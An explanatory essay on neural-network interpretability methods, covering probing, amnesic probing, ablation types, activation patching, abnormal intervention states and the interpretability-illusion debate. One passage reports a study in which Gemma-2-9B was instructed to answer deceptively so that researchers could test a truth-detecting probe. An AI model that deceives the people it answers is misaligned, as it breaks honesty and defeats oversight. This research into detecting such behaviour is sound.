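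A network might not use what a probe can read, for several reasons. Its early layers pass on much detail about the input, and later layers may not use most of it. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which is correlated with part of speech. And a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that probes can do better than chance even on meaningless labels.

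An influential attempt to measure use came from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed information about a property from BERT, an early language model, and measured how well it could still predict words. To remove the information, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could beat guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any deletions was about 94 per cent. The other results, in per cent, were:

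| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could detect where phrases began and ended, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might have used it in an earlier layer. They also found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe detected a property and how much removing it affected BERT's predictions, but they tested only six properties, which is too few to establish much.

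The first row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's hidden state, which would damage almost any ability. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, random deletions did more damage than targeted ones in two of the three cases. They then tried more precise methods, including one that deletes only one direction per label. Accuracy fell to 79 per cent without grammatical relations, 65 per cent without detailed parts of speech and 87 per cent without broad ones, while random deletions hardly changed it. So BERT did use this information, but much less than the original figures suggest. They did not retest phrase boundaries, but the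 problem is less serious there because removing them took so few deletions.

### Where a network uses what it contains

Information can also be readable in one part of a network and used in another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black squares and rectangles. They ran the model on a picture with two objects, copied its activity for one of them, and inserted that activity into a run on a picture that contained only that object. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, even though a probe could not read the count accurately from the copied activity.

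The final layers showed the opposite pattern. A probe could read the count from an object's activity more than 90 per cent of the time, but replacing that activity did not change the model's answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the model had by then copied the count to a separate position, from which it produces its answer. They tested only 20 pairs of simple pictures, so the result shows that such mismatches can occur but not how common they are.

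To check whether a network uses the direction that a probe reads, researchers often delete that direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why this check can fail, using the example of a hidden state that stores the same fact twice, as (y, y). A probe might read only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves the fact in the second, but it ruins the answer if later layers use the first copy and has no effect if they use the second.

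In Jiang's experiments on small networks, a newly trained probe recovered its accuracy after such a deletion. On two tasks that required keeping track of a running result, deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 5 per cent. Deleting directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, reduced it by between 78 and 98 per cent in nine out of ten cases, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by no more than 4 per cent. A researcher who made only the single deletion would have wrongly concluded that the networks did not use the information. In one run, though, a network lost no accuracy even after linear probes had fallen to chance, so it must have kept what it needed in some other form or place.

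### The direction a probe reads

Suppressors are another reason to distrust a probe's direction. If a hidden state holds the two microphone recordings, s + n and n, the best probe for speech subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the speaker starts talking, only the first recording changes, so the state moves in the direction (1, 0). Pushing the state along the probe's direction raises the first recording and lowers the second, a change the speaker can't cause.

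This may partly explain a result in *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026). In Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, probes could read the relevant information almost perfectly from early in training. Yet adding the probe's direction to the hidden state had no detectable effect on the answers in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, and it made the answers worse in four of the other five. A direction that works well for reading a property can work poorly for changing it, so these failures don't show that the models didn't use the information.

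Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared reading and use one feature at a time. They told Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, to answer questions about factual statements deceptively, and applied a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into a few active features from a large stock (here 16,384), and ranked these features in two ways:

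- by how closely the feature's direction matched the probe's
- by the gradient of the model's preference for "true" over "false"

The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common. Removing up to 54 shared features changed as many as 27 per cent of the answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the rest. Removing the shared features then changed 12 per cent of the answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent.

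The shared features had an advantage, because a high gradient already predicts an effect on the answer. The probe's ranking also ignored how active each feature was, and a feature that is never active can't affect anything. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, removing 16 of the probe's features changed 17.6 per cent of the answers instead of 6.1 per cent. So the probe was a better guide to what the model used than the ranking based on its direction alone had indicated.

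Researchers can go badly wrong when they treat a probe's accuracy as the model's knowledge, as a study of medical triage shows. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on descriptions of 400 patients, 144 of whom needed urgent help. The model flagged only 65 of them. But a probe of its hidden states gave a randomly chosen urgent case a higher score than a harmless one 98.2 per cent of the time, and Basu and colleagues concluded that the model knew far more than it acted on.

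The choice of cases may have inflated the probe's score. A physician had written 132 of the 144 urgent cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that only recognised the physician's writing would score about 83 per cent on the same measure. The model probably did have some information about urgency that it failed to use, but this experiment doesn't show how much. Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model by adding a direction to its hidden state. Their best attempt fixed 19 of the 79 urgent cases the model had missed, but made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

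### What each kind of evidence supports

In February 2026, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, proposed a standard for claims about networks. They used Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals, and argued that evidence of one kind does not support claims of the next. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

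| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activity | Refusal is readable from that layer | The model represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention: changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | Changes there affect refusal under the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new tricks |
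| Counterfactual: on one prompt that the model wrongly answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | That change would have caused a refusal in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

The experiments on counting and phrase boundaries support the distinction between the first two rows well. The third row is more debatable. Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching is not enough for a counterfactual claim, because such a claim also needs a model of the hidden factors behind the particular run and of what stays fixed. This is a serious problem in medicine, where nobody can treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. But researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one number changed and everything else the same, and they know all its weights. That seems to be enough evidence for a claim about a specific number in a specific run. The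 problem remains for claims about something like honesty, because researchers then have to decide which numbers to change and which to keep.

Joshi and colleagues also class SHAP and similar scores as evidence of association, because nobody intervenes on the process that produced the data. Janzing and colleagues would disagree, since entering a different number into a program is an intervention on the program. Both descriptions are reasonable. In the example of the fan's microphone, changing the reading changes the model's output, but we learn nothing from this about what makes the speaker talk.

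To see how often researchers overstate their evidence, Joshi and colleagues had a language model grade 185 claims from 50 papers. It graded 53.5 per cent as worded more strongly than the method could support. The figure drops to 47 per cent if we excuse conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and agreement with other language models' grades was only moderate. Many of the disputed claims used the word "encodes", which some authors use to mean only that a probe can read something. An appendix to the paper wrongly says that removing part-of-speech information had a "minimal effect" on BERT. Elazar and colleagues had found that it cut word prediction accuracy from 94 per cent to 62 or even 12 per cent, depending on how detailed the categories were.

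## What ablation and patching reveal about a model's features

A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to reading ripples on a pond. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't represent it.

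On the account of representation that Millière and Buckner adopt, a pattern of internal activity represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, affects behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and could misrepresent the feature. Probes address only the first condition. To test the second, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Drawing on Woodward, Millière and Buckner think such interventions are the most promising way to find out how a network works. They add that the new behaviour must not be a side effect of pushing the network away from its training data, which is hard to guarantee.

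### What to put in a component's place

Nobody can simply take a component out of a running network, because the later layers need some numbers as input. Researchers therefore run the network, overwrite the component's output, let the later layers continue and compare the result with the normal one. The methods differ in what they put in:

| Method | Replacement | Closest philosophical test |
|---|---|---|
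| Zero ablation | Zeros | Lewis's removal of the whole event |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over many inputs | Replacement by one typical variant |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another input, chosen at random | Lewis's comparison of many alterations |
| Activation patching | Its output on a deliberately chosen, contrasting input | Sosa's silencer, which changes one property and keeps the rest |

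Zero ablation is only loosely comparable to Lewis's supposition that nobody had cut the cord. Lewis removed the cut altogether, but a unit set to zero still has a value, which can affect later layers like any other. According to Mueller, researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled unless a unit's default value is 0, as it is for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### A component that always outputs 5

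Suppose a component outputs 5 whatever the input. A later unit adds a signal of either 0 or 2 to that 5 and outputs "yes" if the total is more than 6. The total is normally 5 or 7, so the unit outputs "yes" only when the signal is 2.

Zero ablation lowers the possible totals to 0 and 2, so the unit never outputs "yes". Mean ablation replaces 5 with 5 and changes nothing. Resampling and patching also change nothing, because the component outputs 5 on every other input. The component therefore counts as essential under zero ablation but irrelevant under the other three methods.

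Zero ablation shows whether the rest of the network depends on the component's usual output. The other methods show whether it depends on how that output varies from one input to another. A network can need the output without depending on its variation, much as a match needs oxygen to light, though oxygen doesn't explain why this match lit and another in the same room did not.

Which question matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants a faster network can delete the component if she also lowers the unit's threshold from 6 to 1. She learns from mean ablation that the component conveys nothing about the input, and from zero ablation that she can't delete it without an adjustment like this. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that models cut down to the parts needed for one task had to keep more components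 to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

Mean ablation can insert a value that a component never produces. For example, if a component outputs −1 for singular nouns and +1 for plural ones, and the two are equally common, its mean is 0. Resampling avoids this problem by inserting −1 or +1, but half the time it inserts the wrong one, so the network may treat a singular noun as plural.

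### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, improved on the older methods by distinguishing two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the input, or it can insert information that is false or conflicts with what other components convey, which they called "spoofing". They thought a measure of importance should count only the damage from deleted information.

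Their method, optimal ablation, fixes the component at whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average difference between the network's output with the component fixed at a and its normal output

A constant contains no information about the particular input, so this still deletes everything the component conveyed. No other method that deletes everything can do less damage on average. Inserting random values, for example, does the average damage of many constants, none of which does less damage than the best one. For the example component that outputs 5, any constant above 4 and up to 6 does no damage.

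Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small's ability to name the recipient of a gift. They started each constant at the component's mean and adjusted it by gradient descent. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling. So about 89 per cent of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from using zero as the replacement value, not from losing information.

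They also compared the methods with a form of patching that uses the same sentence with different names. This patching inserts less conflicting information than the older ablations, but someone has to design suitable pairs of inputs for each task. The component rankings from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with those from this patching, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation was an improvement, but the best constant may be a value the component never produces. It could put the network in an unusual state that happens to do little harm on average. Joshi and colleagues also point out that an ablation experiment measures the effect of the particular ablation the researchers chose.

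### Patching in two directions

Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of a model into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". A researcher records a component's activity on the France prompt, inserts it into the Germany run and checks whether the answer becomes "Paris". If it does, the component probably carries information about the country, and the model can use that information to answer.

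Mueller describes the reverse procedure. The researcher starts with the prompt whose answer she wants to explain, inserts activity from the contrasting prompt and checks whether the original answer weakens. For example, she might run the model on "The manager", insert activity from "The managers" and see whether "is" becomes less likely relative to "are".

Restoring an answer tests whether a component's activity is enough to bring it back, while disrupting an answer tests whether the activity is needed. These are close to List and Menzies's two conditions for making a difference. The results can disagree when two components matter:

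| How the two components combine | Disrupting one | Restoring one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough for the answer | The answer stays | The answer returns |
| Both are needed for the answer | The answer disappears | The answer does not return |

A researcher needs to both disrupt and restore activity, because disruption alone will miss components that can replace each other and restoration alone will miss components that work together. The difference between the two methods is easy to overlook in the example of the capitals, because inserting the French activity into the German run restores "Paris" and disrupts "Berlin" at the same time. It is clearer when the second prompt has no good answer, such as when the researcher has scrambled the country's name.

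### States a network never normally enters

Patching can also combine numbers that never occur together. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers and normally lies within 1 of zero, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Replacing the second number in (1, 0) with the second number from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from zero. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some swaps produce an abnormal state unless every value of each number can occur with every combination of the others.

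Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All three intervention methods they examined produced states that were further from the normal ones than expected from ordinary variation. Some experiments seem likely to go further still, such as work they mention in which researchers multiplied the activity of features by as much as 15.

An experiment can be informative even if it puts the model in an abnormal state. Fitting a silencer to a gun that has never had one also puts the gun in a new state, but nobody objects, because the powder and the bullet still work as before. Millière and Buckner describe a similar case from 2021, in which Belinda Li and colleagues gave a language model two stories about beakers of liquid, with a different beaker emptied in each. The researchers combined internal activity from the two runs to represent both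 beakers as empty. No actual text had produced that combination, but the model's continuations were consistent with two empty beakers more often than before. The same procedure failed on a similar network with random weights, so the intervention alone did not produce the result.

Grant and colleagues call an abnormal state harmless if later layers respond as they would to a normal one, though they stress that whether a state counts as harmless depends on what the experiment is meant to establish. They call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that no normal input activates. To show how this can happen, they built a tiny network that sorts states of four numbers into two classes, A and B. Each of its three units computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. The network classifies a state as A if the three outputs add up to more than 0.

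To turn a B into an A, an experimenter might add the average difference between the two classes, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the normal B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The total rises from 0 to 0.5, and the network answers A, as the experimenter predicted. But the only active unit is one that stays at 0 for every normal A and B. The answer changed because the negative fourth number, which never occurs normally, activated this unit. The result therefore doesn't confirm that the network separates A from B along this direction.

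The patched state can also respond differently from normal states when the context changes. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. The patched state switches to C once the signal passes 0.75, whereas by their equations the normal states need a signal above 1.25. An experiment that used only signals below 0.75 would not reveal this difference.

To confirm that the abnormal state was responsible, Grant and colleagues suggest moving it to the nearest mixture of normal A states, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The total then falls to 0 and the answer is no longer A. This check is less convincing than it looks, because the network doesn't classify that mixture as A even without patching. The mixture is exactly the average of the two normal A states, and an average of normal states can be abnormal, as 0 is when the only normal values are −1 and +1.

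### Detecting and reducing abnormal states

Grant and colleagues trained an alignment to keep patched states close to normal states with the same values. On simulated data with ten classes, this reduced the distance between patched and normal states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still gave the predicted answer more than 99 per cent of the time. Alignments with smaller distances also worked better on classes not used in training, and distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in performance on those classes.

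These figures come from a small network and artificial data, so they may not carry over to language models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a modest amount of the same training reduced the distance without reducing accuracy, but Grant and colleagues acknowledge that hidden pathways could still be active even when the distance is smaller.

Software can now check for the problem automatically. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a tool for studying reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. The tool records each component's normal activity, measures how far a patched value is from the mean relative to the normal spread, and flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if the patch changes the output by less than 10 per cent of the original difference between the two responses, and pernicious otherwise.

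Both thresholds are questionable. For a single number, about 5 per cent of normal values are more than two standard deviations from the mean. But if a component has 100 independent dimensions, its normal activity typically lies at a distance of about 10 from the mean on this measure, so a limit of 2 would flag nearly all normal activity unless the software rescales the distance.

The size of an effect is also weak evidence of how it came about. In Grant and colleagues' tiny network, adding the same average difference to the other B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). This state is also abnormal, and it changes the answer to A, but through a unit that is also active for one of the normal A states. Under the tool's rule, such a patch would count as pernicious if its distance exceeded the limit, even though it uses an ordinary pathway.

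### The dispute over patching a single direction

Researchers often patch one direction in a hidden state instead of a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this can change a model's behaviour through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x, using three hidden units:

- The first unit equals x but has no effect on the output.
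- The second unit is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.
- The third unit equals x and passes it to the output.

The output is twice the second unit plus the third. When x is 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and when x is 5, it is (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit from the x = 5 run into the x = 1 run gives a hidden state of (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

Now suppose someone patches along a direction that combines the first two units equally. The rule for patching along a direction v of length 1 is

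new state = old state + [(source state − old state) · v] × v

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch spreads this difference over the first two units, adding 2 to each. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is again 5. The result is the same as if this direction normally carried x to the output, but the second unit is never active in a normal run. Sutter and colleagues' later example of grammatical gender and number relies on the same kind of combination.

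Makelov and colleagues found what they took to be a real case in GPT-2 small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John give something away, the model has to predict "Mary". To do so, it uses information about whether the repeated name, John, came first or second. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this information in two places. One was a block of neurons in a middle layer, and the other was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then patched between sentences in which the names had swapped places:

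| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block of neurons | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without the part later layers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. Replacing the whole block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, yet patching one direction inside it nearly halved that preference. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect anything by itself eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal. The researchers concluded that the residual stream carries the information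 about position and that the apparent signal in the block is an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects good explanations. Even the third unit in the copying network has a part that doesn't affect the output. They calculated that, with that part removed, the patch produces an output of only 1.8 instead of 5. By this standard, the unit that alone determines the output would count as an illusion.

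Their calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If we restore its length, as the rule for patching requires, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that restoring the length would make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss. The test still can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, because the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5. The output depends on only one combination of the three units, so once we remove the part of each direction that doesn't affect the output, all directions that can affect it become the same. GPT-2's block of neurons affects 768 numbers instead of one, so the objection doesn't directly apply to it.

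Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The intervention changed at most 4.2 per cent of answers, which they took as a failure to find anything relevant. In their own work on another language model, interventions produced the predicted answer about 85 per cent of the time, even in demanding tests. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the change in preference is a better measure, because several components usually contribute to an answer and three changes of 46.7 per cent would together reverse it. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the result.

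The deeper disagreement is about what such an effect means. Makelov and colleagues consider whether the block contains two signals about position that normally cancel out, so that patching one upsets the balance, but they find it implausible that so many blocks would contain such pairs. Wu and colleagues would count such a pair as an interesting discovery about the network. They point out that x − x + x copies x in two different ways, and that no rule determines which copy is the real one. Makelov and colleagues concede something similar for the small network, where choosing different axes makes the illusory direction the working one. In GPT-2, however, such a change would mix activity from different components.

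Both sides accept that patching the direction changes the output, so the direction in the block can change GPT-2's answer. It is harder to claim that GPT-2 used this direction to answer these sentences. Patching the whole block gave the block the activity it has when the names are swapped, and this did not move the answer towards the wrong name.

### Finding a fact and editing it

The same distinction matters to researchers who want to correct what a model has learned. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing to locate facts in a model. They added random noise to the model's activity for the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the normal activity in one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. They also devised a way to edit the model's weights to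 change its answer.

Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that where tracing locates a fact barely predicts where editing it works best. As Makelov and colleagues describe the finding, editing can succeed even in weights that supposedly don't contain the fact.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that patching along a single direction has approximately the same effect as the edit, which adds a simple adjustment to a layer's weights. An edit can therefore create a new pathway to the answer, just as a patch can, whether or not the layer already stored the fact. Hase and colleagues' result is also compatible with tracing having located the facts in the wrong place.

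Other researchers have found that editing one fact in a model often fails to change related ones. If a model has really learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it should also stop placing the tower in France. We would expect this failure if an edit overrides one answer and leaves the rest of the model's information unchanged.

### Testing the methods themselves

Researchers can evaluate these methods on a task whose structure they already know. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing the board or the rules. Researchers can work out the true position from the moves. Millière and Buckner report that Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in the model's activity that represent each square as empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they changed a square's representation from empty to occupied,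 the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Another group found that shallow versions of the model did not use such a representation to choose moves.

For most of a language model's abilities, nobody has an independent list of the important components. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, therefore scores methods by the results of interventions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used it. In one track, entrants look for circuits, the parts of a model that perform a task, and are scored on how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. In the other, they look for where the model represents a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in 12 + 9, and are scored on whether changing it alters the answer as predicted.

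In the benchmark's first results, distributed alignment search was the best method for locating variables, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. In the competition, entrants improved on the track for finding the relevant parts by combining several methods and discarding components whose contributions were unstable. On the track for locating variables, methods with non-linear functions brought substantial gains.

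The second improvement is harder to interpret, because Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps could align an algorithm even with an untrained network. A higher score on this track means that a method controls the model's answers better. The method may also have found the variable the model uses, but the score alone can't establish that. Entrants could run the same method on an untrained copy of the model, as Li and colleagues did with a randomised network in the beaker experiment. If the method scored just as well there, the score would not be evidence of anything the model had learned.
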